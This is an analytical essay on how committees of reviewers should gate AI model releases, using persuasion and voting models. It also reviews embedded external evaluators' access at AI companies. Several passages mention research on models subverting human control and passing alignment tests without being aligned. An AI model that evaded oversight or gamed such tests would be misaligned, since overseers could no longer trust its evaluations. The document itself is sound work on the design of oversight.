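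The result also depends on the decision maker being able to buy as much or as little evidence as she likes. Matysková and Montes point out that it can fail if she can buy only one test of fixed accuracy for a small fee. Suppose that 30 models in 100 are safe, and that a reviewer with a break-even belief of 0.6 has a single test that is right 80% of the time and costs her 0.01. If the developer shows her nothing, the test is barely worth running. It passes 24 safe models and 14 unsafe ones, and she approves all 38. To make her approve without testing, the developer would have to raise her belief to about 0.85, which it could do for only 35 models in 100. The developer therefore does better by showing her nothing and letting her run the test, and she blocks six safe models. Akkar's assumption about costs rules this case out, but an outside evaluator with a single off-the-shelf test would be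 in a similar position.

### Why no other voting rule does better

By Lemma 1, every single decider approves all safe models and costs the committee nothing, so the best is the one with the highest approval threshold, who approves the fewest unsafe models. Theorem 1 extends the comparison to every voting rule. From here on, *q* means the highest approval threshold on the committee.

Akkar first shows that a belief of *q* is enough to get approval from any committee, under any voting rule. At that belief, each reviewer wants the model approved, because *q* is at least as high as her own break-even belief. If she expects her colleagues to run no tests and to vote for approval, she only has to decide whether to run a test before she votes.

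If she were deciding alone, voting against the model after a bad result would cut the chance of approval from 1 to 0. On a committee, it might cut the chance only to *m*, a number above 0. The test is then worth 1 − *m* times as much to her but costs the same. Since *q* is at least as high as her own threshold, she wouldn't buy the test if she were deciding alone, so she won't buy it on the committee either.

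In the earlier example, a perfect test costs the reviewer 0.05. At a belief of 0.97, the test is worth only 0.03 to her as a single decider, so she doesn't run it. It is worth the same under unanimity, where her vote alone can stop the release. If her vote against would only halve the chance of approval, the test is worth 0.015. Under simple majority, with two colleagues already in favour, it is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies to each of her colleagues, so at a belief of *q* they can all vote for approval without testing, and none has a reason to do anything else.

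The developer can therefore take the test it would have designed for the most demanding reviewer and use it on any committee. It will win approval with probability at least *p*/*q*, and it will switch to a different test only if that gives it at least as high a chance of approval. So no voting rule leads to fewer approvals than dictatorship by the most demanding reviewer.

Suppose that half of 100 models are safe and *q* is 0.95. The most demanding reviewer approves 52.6 of them on average, all 50 safe ones and 2.6 unsafe ones. Any other rule must approve at least 52.6, and at most 50 can be safe, so at least 2.6 must be unsafe. If it approves 60, at least ten are unsafe. The reviewers also lose nothing under the dictatorship, so it meets all three criteria. In the last line of his proof, Akkar writes that it "never blocks a bad policy", but he means "good". If *p* is already above *q*, every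 rule leads to the approval of every model, so all the rules tie.

Suppose three reviewers decide by simple majority and have approval thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. The developer needs only two votes, so it can stop once the reviewers' belief that the model is safe reaches 0.8, and ignore the strictest reviewer. At least a quarter of the unsafe models then get through, compared with 5% if the strictest reviewer decides alone.

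Even the most lenient of the three reviewers should want the strictest to decide, although the two would often vote differently on the same evidence. Handing a decision to someone stricter usually means losing some good proposals, but here the strictest reviewer still approves every safe model because the developer responds to her higher standard by running a better test. This holds only if the developer can run exactly the test that satisfies her.

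A committee would find it hard to get the same benefit by promising to reject any model without conclusive evidence. Alonso and Câmara explain that once the politician produces very good but inconclusive evidence, most of the voters would rather approve than keep their word. They could try to write the promise into a contract, but the minority would struggle to prove in court that a test had not been informative enough. A voting rule is much easier to enforce. Giving the decision to a strict reviewer has the same advantage, since she needs no promise to hold out for better evidence. At a belief of 0.85, a reviewer with a threshold of 0.95 will either block the model or test it herself.

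### How much evidence the developer supplies

Akkar's Proposition 2 is about information provision alone. Under any voting rule, the developer gains nothing from a test that is more informative than the one it would use on the most demanding reviewer. That test leaves the committee's belief at either zero or *q*. A more informative test could only split the belief at *q*, because a belief of zero is already certain. Some models would then end up above *q*, where they would have been approved anyway, and others would fall below it and might now be blocked.

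In his introduction, Akkar makes the stronger claim that letting the most demanding reviewer decide gets more information out of the lobbyist than any other rule would. This is also right if "more" is read as "at least as much". When *p* is below *q*, the developer never needs to push anyone's belief above *q*. Any test that keeps beliefs between zero and *q* is, in Blackwell's sense, no more informative than the one that moves them to either zero or *q*.

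Akkar warns that the dictatorship wins only partly because it extracts the most evidence from the developer. Another rule might extract less but encourage the reviewers to investigate more, which could in principle leave the committee better informed overall. This doesn't happen because the developer can always fall back on the test designed for the most demanding reviewer, after which no reviewer chooses to investigate further. The developer would use that test if the reviewers' own tests were going to reduce its approvals. Under any other rule, then, reviewers investigate only when the developer gets at least as many approvals by letting them as it would with that test.

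### Would unanimity do as well?

Requiring unanimity is the obvious alternative, since it also lets the strictest reviewer stop a release. Earlier work suggests that no other rule does better when reviewers cannot run tests. Alonso and Câmara showed that if voters agree on how to rank the possible states of the world, persuading a group under a given voting rule is equivalent to persuading one representative voter, who is harder to persuade when the rule requires more votes. If the voters would also agree on the decision once they knew the facts, then all of them, including the most lenient, weakly prefer each increase in the number of votes required, up to unanimity.

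Bardhi and Guo reached the same conclusion for a project that is either good for every voter or bad for every voter. Under unanimity, the persuader has to satisfy only the strictest voter, and the others then approve too. The false approval rate is the formula above with the strictest voter's break-even belief *t* in place of *q*. Under unanimity, the result is the same whether the voters see the evidence publicly or privately.

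Under other voting rules, advising voters privately can make a very large difference. Bardhi and Guo found that when approval doesn't require a unanimous vote, a persuader who can give each voter separate, coordinated advice can make approval practically certain. He advises nearly everyone to approve nearly all the time, so one person's vote rarely matters. He also coordinates the advice so that when a vote does matter, the project is usually good. A voter who considers the case where her vote is decisive therefore has good reason to approve. This doesn't work on a single decider, because her vote always matters. Akkar's results still hold if the lobbyist can speak to each member privately.

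Akkar's theorem assumes the reviewers agree that safe models should be released and unsafe ones should not, so it does not cover reviewers who would still disagree if they knew the facts. Alonso and Câmara give an example of such disagreement with three voters and three equally likely states. In each state, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two each lose 1. Without evidence, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. A politician then runs a test that rules out one of the three states. The voter who would have gained in that state now knows she will lose, but the other two each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes. The proposal therefore always passes under simple majority, and each voter loses 0.3 on average. Requiring unanimity would protect all three voters, while a single decider would protect only herself.

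Under Akkar's assumptions, unanimity matches the dictatorship exactly in at least two cases. If no reviewer can test, *q* equals *t* and the strictest reviewer's vote decides the outcome. If only the most demanding reviewer can test, the others can vote yes and leave the decision to her. When several reviewers can test, the theorem guarantees only that unanimity does no better than the dictatorship. Akkar does not prove that it does worse, or say exactly when the two tie.

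Unanimity can do worse, because a strict reviewer may rely on someone else's investigation. Bardhi and Guo describe an earlier finding by Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole that a pessimistic voter who would never investigate a project on her own may rubber-stamp it once a more moderate voter has investigated and approved it.

The same thing can happen in Akkar's set-up. Suppose half of all models are safe and two reviewers must both approve a release. The lenient reviewer has a break-even belief of 0.45 and can test cheaply, so she tests whenever her belief is between 0.05 and 0.85. The strict reviewer has a break-even belief of 0.8, finds testing expensive, and has an approval threshold of 0.9. If the strict reviewer decides alone, the developer gets approval for 55.6 models in 100, of which 5.6 are unsafe.

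Under unanimity, the developer can do better by showing the reviewers nothing. The lenient reviewer then runs her own test, which raises her belief that the model is safe to 0.85 for 56.25% of models and lowers it to 0.05 for the rest. The strict reviewer knows that her vote matters only when her colleague votes yes, and that 85% of the models her colleague supports are safe. That is above her break-even belief, so she is willing to vote yes every time. If testing costs follow the squared-distance formula, her own test isn't worth the cost, because she would have to run it before knowing how her colleague will vote.

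The two reviewers together approve about 8.4 unsafe models instead of 5.6 and block about 2.2 safe ones. The lenient reviewer also has to pay for her test. The developer might find another test it prefers, but it would then get at least 56.25 approvals, so at least 6.25 unsafe models would still be released. The strict reviewer has a veto throughout but never has a reason to use it.

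## Which reviewer is the most demanding?

Under Akkar's theorem, the reviewer with the highest approval threshold *q* decides, and she isn't always the most cautious. A reviewer keeps testing beyond her break-even belief *t* only if testing is easy enough to be worthwhile. A very cautious reviewer who can hardly test may therefore accept the developer's evidence sooner than a less cautious colleague with a good laboratory.

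### How the cost of testing sets the threshold

Akkar doesn't specify a cost function for testing, but a simple one shows how much the cost matters. Suppose it is *k* × belief², so that a test costs the reviewer *k* times the average squared distance it moves her belief. *k* is high if testing is hard for her, perhaps because she has few staff or little access to the model. Cost is measured in units of her loss from one false approval, so *k* is also high if she cares little about the outcome of the decision.

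Take a reviewer whose belief is exactly *t*, so that approving and blocking are both worth zero to her. Written in terms of *t*, the value of approval at any belief *r* is (*r* − *t*)/*t*. If a test raises her belief to *t* + *d*, approving is therefore worth *d*/*t*. If the test lowers her belief to *t* − *d*, she blocks and gets nothing. Her beliefs must average *t*, so each result comes up half the time. After subtracting the cost, the test is worth

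*d*/(2*t*) − *k* × *d*².

This is largest when *d* = 1/(4*kt*). A lopsided test with the same distance between its two results would be worth less to her. As Lemma 1 showed, she ends up at the same two beliefs wherever she starts between them, so her approval threshold is

*q* = *t* + 1/(4*kt*).

Her lower threshold, below which she blocks without testing, is *t* − 1/(4*kt*). This formula is an illustration derived from Akkar's model and does not appear in his paper. It holds when both thresholds lie between 0 and 1.

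For a reviewer with a break-even belief of 0.8, when half of all models are safe, it gives these results:

| Cost of testing *k* | Approval threshold *q* | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Too high for any test | 0.80 | 25% |
| 25 | 0.81 | 23% |
| 6.25 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 3.125 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 5% |
| 1.5625 or less | 1.00 | 0% |

When testing costs too much, *q* falls to *t*, because the developer knows the reviewer won't test and only has to convince her that approving is slightly better than blocking. Once *k* falls to about 1.56, she approves only when she is certain, so the developer has to disclose everything. That cut-off comes from the quadratic cost formula. With an entropy-based cost, which also belongs to Akkar's family, the last steps towards certainty cost so much that *q* gets close to 1 without reaching it.

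### A cautious reviewer with poor access

Suppose one reviewer is cautious but has poor access to the model (*t* = 0.8, *k* = 6.25), and her colleague is less cautious but has good access (*t* = 0.6, *k* = 1.25). If both start from a belief of 0.5, a test that settled the question completely would cost the first reviewer 1.56, which is more than her loss from a false approval, and would cost her colleague 0.31.

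The less cautious reviewer is the more demanding of the two, with an approval threshold of 0.93 under the formula, compared with 0.85 for the more cautious reviewer.

| Shared belief that the model is safe | Cautious reviewer, poor access | Less cautious reviewer, good access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | blocks | tests |
| 0.80 | tests | tests |
| 0.90 | approves | tests |
| 0.95 | approves | approves |

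If half of all models are safe, the developer gets 18% of unsafe models past the cautious reviewer and 7% past her colleague. But if both reviewers thought a model was 70% likely to be safe and had to vote without testing it, the cautious reviewer would block it and her colleague would approve it. A committee that chose its single decider based on such votes would wrongly choose the cautious reviewer, who lets more unsafe models through.

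This happens only when the difference in access is large. If two reviewers have the same *k*, the more cautious one has the higher *q* wherever the formula holds. In this example, the less cautious reviewer has the higher *q* only when her *k* is below about 1.67, which means her tests can cost at most slightly more than a quarter of what her colleague's cost.

### How much access do outside assessors have?

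Gaps of that size are plausible for frontier models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by querying the model. For some of the most important questions, an outsider's testing cost is close to infinite. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

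Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that it also decides what falls into those categories.

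These terms were a large improvement for METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

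| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with internal tools and open contact with employees | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and researchers | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
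| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within which METR sets its own priorities | Publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests; OpenAI decides on any further access | Controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

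Talking to employees is one of the easiest ways to learn where a company's evidence is weak, and it is what OpenAI's terms restrict most. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can tell the public when OpenAI refuses. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to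 deepen the relationships.

Limited access may restrict what assessors can conclude. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research set out to examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would detect an attempt. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had limited its access, and that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

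Restrictions on publication make it harder for others to learn from an assessor, but they don't make testing harder for her, because she has already seen the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, not just the categories it had described three weeks earlier. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the missing material could help other developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

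### Can any assessor block a release?

The terms these organisations have described don't give assessors the power to block a release. Assessors are advisers in the sense used earlier, because they never have a vote and in most cases have less access than an employee. Anthropic doesn't need METR's approval, so METR's approval threshold doesn't directly change what Anthropic must prove before a release, however low METR's testing costs become.

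Transluce comes closest to having a route into the decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can review release decisions, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. If directors can rely on an assessor's work, learning about a model takes them less effort. Their own approval threshold then rises, even if they are no more cautious than before. The effect is likely to be small so far, because Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks and its job does not include reporting on each new model.

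The lack of a vote may also explain why developers are willing to give reviewers access. A developer that gave better access to the person who decides would make its own approval harder to win, as Matysková and Montes's result on cheaper tests implies. Giving that access to an adviser loses the developer fewer approvals, if any, and may earn it some public trust.

### How would anyone identify her?

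Akkar assumes that everyone knows each reviewer's stakes and testing costs. At a real gate, these are mostly private. Asking a reviewer is the easiest way to find out, but she has a reason to exaggerate how demanding she is. If the developer believes that her threshold is 0.95 when it is really 0.85, it will supply better evidence than she needs, and she loses nothing by it. The developer can work this out, so it will discount what she says. Reviewers with the preferences Akkar describes could be honest with each other, since they all gain when the most demanding of them decides. But they would have to keep the answer from the developer or find some way to prove it.

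The theorem's guarantee that no safe model is blocked also depends on the developer knowing which reviewer it has to satisfy. Suppose the less cautious reviewer in the example is the single decider, but the developer mistakes her for someone with a threshold of 0.85 and designs its test accordingly. When that test leaves her belief that a model is safe at 0.85, she runs her own test. If half of all models are safe, she approves about 51 models in 100 and blocks two safe ones. If the developer had known her real threshold, it would have won approval for about 54, including every safe model.

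Past behaviour is better evidence than a statement, as long as observers look at the right behaviour. If a reviewer keeps asking for evidence after her colleagues are satisfied, that is a more useful sign than a vote against a model, which may only show that she is cautious. METR (2026) did something like this in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the company's evidence alone, but was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

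That review is a reasonably good sign that METR is demanding, since METR criticised a company whose cooperation it needs. It is weaker evidence of how METR would behave with a veto. A critical review of a model already on the market causes the developer some embarrassment, but a veto could cost it months of sales, so the reviewer would face more pressure.

Real reviewers may also disagree about the risk itself, which Akkar's shared prior rules out, so they may behave differently even if they have the same threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. A reviewer who approves a model after such a test may have a low threshold, or she may trust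 the test more than her colleagues do. Redactions make it harder to tell which explanation is right, because outsiders can't see what convinced her.

### Who should appoint her?

All the reviewers in the model want the most demanding one to decide. The developer wins approval for a share *p*/*q* of models, so it prefers the reviewer with the lowest *q*.

At present developers choose their own outside assessors. OpenAI selected all four of its partners and must approve the individual Transluce staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It had already published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). These powers would let a developer find a lenient reviewer if it wanted one, though there are good reasons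 for each of them. A company has to control who has access to its most sensitive systems, and publishing a weakness before it is fixed could help an attacker.

Such a developer wouldn't need to appoint anyone who looked lenient. It could choose the cautious reviewer with poor access, who has the stricter reputation but a threshold of only 0.85. Or it could accept the less cautious reviewer and then restrict her access. If her *k* rose from 1.25 to 6.25, her approval threshold would fall from 0.93 to 0.67, and the share of unsafe models she approved would rise from 7% to 50%, even though her views about safety hadn't changed. A committee choosing a single decider should therefore settle the reviewer's access when it makes the appointment, because the appointment alone guarantees very little.

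Gyges (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat no, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its detailed terms, but those terms don't resolve his objection about authority.

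The social ties are harder to judge. Friends inside a company may make a reviewer reluctant to block its models, which lowers *t*, but they may also tell her where to look, which lowers *k*. These effects move *q* in opposite directions in the formula. Under Anthropic's own standard for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but the standard doesn't address friendships. A separate danger is that the developer captures a reviewer outright, which is one reason a committee might want more than one person to decide.

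A government or another body outside the company could appoint the reviewer and pay for her work. Public funding would help only if she kept her access when she became inconvenient. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

### Why the model favours near certainty

In Akkar's model, a committee that could recruit its single decider from anywhere would do best to choose someone almost impossible to satisfy. When half of all AI models are safe, raising the decider's threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the share of unsafe models she approves from 11% to 1%, and raising it to 0.999 cuts that share to 0.1%. Every safe model still passes, so greater strictness never does harm.

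This conclusion assumes that evidence is free for the developer, so that it is always able and willing to run a test that gets every safe model over the threshold, however high. Akkar calls this assumption "very powerful" and a key driver of his results. If the developer can't produce evidence that strong, the reviewer who demands 0.999 may block safe models along with unsafe ones, and a more lenient decision-maker may do better.

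The theoretical model also requires every reviewer to be willing to approve an AI model that she knows is safe. Someone who opposes all frontier releases on principle doesn't meet this condition, but she would be hard to distinguish from the ideal candidate, because both would repeatedly reject models and ask for better evidence. The committee would learn which of them it had appointed only when a developer produced evidence that should be enough for approval.

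## Does giving one reviewer the decision lead to more investigation?

Giving one reviewer the decision makes the developer investigate more and the reviewers investigate less. In Akkar's model, when the most demanding reviewer decides, the developer provides the most information and the reviewers acquire none themselves.

An auditor who visited such a gate would probably be alarmed. The decider reads the developer's own report, orders no tests, and approves the model whenever the report is good. A lazy or captured reviewer would do the same. The decider would respond differently from such a reviewer to a weaker report, but the auditor never sees this because the developer never sends one.

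### A testing team with nothing to do

Suppose the earlier reviewer, whose ability to test raises her approval threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, decides alone and has a testing team. The developer meets the higher threshold, so the team runs no tests and changes none of her decisions. It still prevents unsafe releases, because if a manager closed it to save money, the developer would weaken its own test to match her lower threshold. When half of all models are safe, she would then approve 12.5 unsafe models in every 100 she reviewed, instead of 5.6.

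The number of tests a team runs is therefore a poor measure of its value, because it is zero both when the threat of testing works perfectly and when the team is so weak that the developer can ignore it. The evidence the developer volunteers, and whether it gets worse after a cut to the team's budget or access, would be a more useful measure.

In Akkar's model, the threat costs nothing to maintain because reviewers pay only for the tests they run. A real team must be paid even in years when it runs no tests. Its skills may also fade without practice, and the decider's threshold would then slip towards 0.8, as it would if the manager cut the budget. It may be worth running a few tests that would be pointless in the model, to keep the team in practice and remind the developer that it exists.

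The reviewer doesn't lose much by leaving the work to the developer. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 75 models in 100 are safe and that her own test would move her belief that a model is safe to either 0.7 or 0.9. With that test, she would approve only 25 models, 2.5 of them unsafe, and block 52.5 safe ones. With the developer's evidence, she approves all 75 safe models and 8.3 unsafe ones. If she values approving a safe model at 0.25 and approving an unsafe one at −1, her 100 decisions are worth 10.4 with the developer's evidence and 3.1 with her own, even before she pays for the tests.

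### Why reviewers leave the testing to one another

If no developer supplies evidence, the reviewers have to find it themselves, and sharing the decision gives each of them less reason to look. A reviewer's test can change the outcome only if her vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome given how her colleagues vote. The value of the test is therefore the probability that her vote is pivotal, multiplied by how much the test improves the decision when it is.

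With five reviewers and simple majority, a vote is pivotal when the other four split two against two. If each of the four is equally likely to approve or block, this happens 37.5% of the time. Under unanimity, a vote is pivotal only when all four colleagues approve, which happens 6% of the time if each approves half the time and 66% of the time if each approves nine times in ten. The 66% overstates the incentive to investigate, because if the colleagues are voting on real evidence, their four approvals already strongly suggest that the model is safe, and a fifth test is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

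A single decider's vote is always pivotal, so she has the strongest reason to test. She is also the only one with any reason to. Which effect matters more depends on the size of the committee, as a simple game shows. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, studied groups that must guess by majority vote which of two equally likely states is the true one. Every member wins *M* points if the group is right and nothing if it is wrong. Before voting, each can pay *c* points for a private signal that is right with probability *x*. If *P* is the chance that her vote is pivotal, the signal is worth buying when

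(*x* − ½) × *P* ≥ *c*/*M*.

If the prize for a correct decision is 100 points and a signal is right 70% of the time, the signal is worth 20 points to someone deciding alone. In a group of three, if the other two members buy signals and vote on them, they disagree 42% of the time, so a signal is worth 8.4 points to the third member. In a group of seven, the chance of casting the deciding vote is at most about 31%, so the signal is worth at most 6.25 points. In a group of 13, it is worth at most 4.5 points.

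At a price of 8 points, a single decider therefore buys one signal and is right 70% of the time. In a group of three, every member buys a signal, and the group is right 78% of the time. In a group of seven, nobody buys, and the group is right only 50% of the time. Without a developer, a small committee can beat a single decider, but a slightly larger one can do much worse than either. *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* similarly finds that a committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing correctly, in a model where members can buy better information at a rising cost and the community can pay them for serving.

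### How a committee can motivate its members

A committee can also reduce free-riding by changing the standard of evidence. Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, studied members who each choose how much evidence to collect and then pool it. He found that they should commit in advance to a rule that makes it harder to reach the decision they already favour. Suppose every reviewer leans towards release. Each knows that the committee will probably release the model whatever she finds, so she has little reason to collect more evidence. If the committee must block the model unless the evidence for its safety is very strong, a safe model could be blocked for lack of evidence, so each reviewer has more reason to investigate.

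A slightly stricter standard barely worsens the committee's decisions, because it changes the outcome only for models about which the reviewers were nearly indifferent. It also makes every reviewer work harder, so a little extra strictness is always worthwhile. Li and Suen add that larger committees need more extra strictness because their members free-ride more, but that too much eventually reduces effort again. By the same reasoning, though, reviewers who lean towards blocking should make approval slightly easier than they would like. Akkar's committee, by contrast, always does best when its most demanding member decides, whichever way the others lean.

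Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, went further and let the designer of a committee use any rule, including a lottery, to turn its members' reports into a decision. The members are identical, each can buy one signal, and nobody can check whether they did. A designer who always follows the evidence can get *n* members to buy signals only if the last signal improves the decision by at least its cost. To get more members to buy signals, she has to ignore the evidence some of the time. Gerardi and Yariv proved that the best rule sometimes ignores the evidence when the cost of a signal is low enough and more people are available than would buy signals under a rule that always follows the evidence.

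A committee can be encouraged to investigate by a rule that sometimes releases a model with one favourable report fewer than the evidence requires. Under a rule that follows the evidence, a member who skips the test and reports "safe" does little harm, because her report matters only in close cases, where releasing and blocking are almost equally good. Under the more lenient rule, the same report could release a model that is probably unsafe, so she would rather test it. Such a rule is hard to imagine at a real gate, because few governments or companies could defend releasing a model against the evidence in order to make reviewers do their tests.

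Changing the number of votes needed for approval is more practical. In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) let the designer choose only the committee's size and the number of votes it needs. He found that unanimity or near-unanimity can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. This condition doesn't depend on the members' preferences or the cost of information. His working paper, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals*, reports that it also holds when members differ.

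Suppose five reviewers each run a test that is right 70% of the time and vote on the result. A safe model passes all five tests only 17% of the time, so requiring unanimity would block most safe models. Unanimity also gives each reviewer less reason to test. If half of all models are safe, her vote decides the outcome about 12% of the time under unanimity, compared with 26% under simple majority. If the tests were right 95% of the time, a safe model would pass all five 77% of the time. Tests for whether a model might deceive its overseers are probably closer to 70% accurate than 95%, which is a reason to be careful about giving every reviewer a veto when the reviewers have to find the evidence themselves.

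The designer could also control what reviewers know about each other. *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (Gershkov and Szentes, 2009) proves that for a group with identical preferences, the best procedure is to ask members one at a time, in random order, to gather information and report it, without telling them their place in the order or what others have reported. A reviewer who knew that three colleagues had already found a model safe might not bother to test it. If she knows only that she has been asked to test it, she can't rule out that her report will decide whether the model is released, so she has more reason to investigate.

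### Extreme opponents as investigators

Most of these models assume that members want the same thing. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, asked whom a designer should appoint if candidates disagree about which mistake is worse. In her optimal committee, one member leans moderately towards the status quo, and all the others are extremely opposed to it. Changing the status quo takes a unanimous vote, so the moderate member decides and the others gather the evidence.

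At a gate that withholds models by default, a moderately cautious reviewer would make the decision, and people who badly want models released would investigate. Like everyone, the investigators have some interest in preventing mistakes, but they also want to change the reviewer's mind, which Zhao calls the incentive to reduce disagreement. More precise evidence can move her belief further, so they are willing to collect a lot of it. People who agreed with her from the start would not have this second motive. Zhao found that, for the same reason, a more polarised committee collects more evidence in total under any fixed voting rule.

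Zhao's committee resembles Akkar's gate in that one person decides and people who want to change her mind do the investigating. But Zhao's decider has to be moderate, because if nothing could persuade her, her opponents would collect no evidence. Akkar's decider can be almost impossible to satisfy because the developer can produce evidence without using any resources, whereas Zhao's investigators must use more resources to make their evidence more precise.

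This difference in who pays also explains most of the disagreement between Akkar and the earlier economists. Their committees had to persuade their own members to investigate, and a committee that handed the decision to one member would lose everyone else's evidence. In the game with the 70% signal, a three-member committee that did this would be right 70% of the time instead of 78%. Akkar's committee loses nothing by doing so, because the developer's evidence already makes further testing pointless for everyone. Akkar also notes that his advice is unusually simple, because reviewers' biases and testing costs affect only which of them should decide. In Persico's and Gerardi and Yariv's models, those factors and the accuracy of the members' information can change the best voting rule, the best committee size, or both.

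So the older advice still applies wherever the developer has no evidence to give, or no reason to look for any. If reviewers are worried about a danger that the developer has never tested for and could not easily test for, they must share the work of investigating it among themselves, and giving one of them the decision may leave most of that work undone.

### What reviewers expect of each other

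Akkar's result also depends on his assumption that reviewers settle on the outcome the developer likes best. Under this assumption, once everyone's belief has reached *q*, the highest approval threshold on the committee, each reviewer expects the others to approve the model without testing it and does the same.

But the reviewers might expect each other to test. Suppose three reviewers decide by simple majority. If two of them test, and each has an independent 20% chance of voting no as a result, they split 32% of the time, and the third reviewer's vote then decides. A split would also mean that one of them had found something wrong, so the model would look less safe than it did at *q*, and a test by the third reviewer could be more useful. Akkar compares this to the "encouragement effect", which Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris described in 1999, where one person's experiments give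 others a reason to experiment.

He doesn't work out when reviewers would behave like this or how good their decisions would be. If they did behave this way, the developer could no longer count on a belief of *q* to win approval from every committee, and the proof that no voting rule beats the dictatorship would no longer hold. A committee whose members tested out of habit might block more unsafe models than the most demanding reviewer would on her own, but its members would have to pay for the tests and might also block some safe models. The dictatorship would work as before, since the single decider doesn't need to guess how anyone else will vote.

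Simple majority allows another odd outcome, in which reviewers approve a model they would rather block because each thinks her vote won't change the result. Akkar points out that his results hold even if we rule out such votes, because every reviewer prefers approval at a belief of *q*.

His choice of outcome is reasonable if reviewers are busy and would welcome an excuse not to test. It is less convincing for organisations that exist to test models and whose reputations would suffer if another reviewer found a fault they had missed.

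### How people behave in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people free-ride as much as the theory implies. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran their game with 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The computer assigned each group a red or a blue jar, and students could pay to see the colour of one ball before voting on which jar they had. In most sessions 70% of the balls matched the jar's colour, and in the rest all of them did. Everyone played 25 rounds, in a new group each time. Each correct decision earned 100 points, or one dollar.

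| Group size | Accuracy of signal | Price in points | Members who should buy | Members who bought | Groups that should be right | Groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 3 | 70% | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 3 | 70% | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 7 | 70% | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 7 | 70% | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 13 | 70% | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
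| 3 | 100% | 8 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 7 | 100% | 8 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

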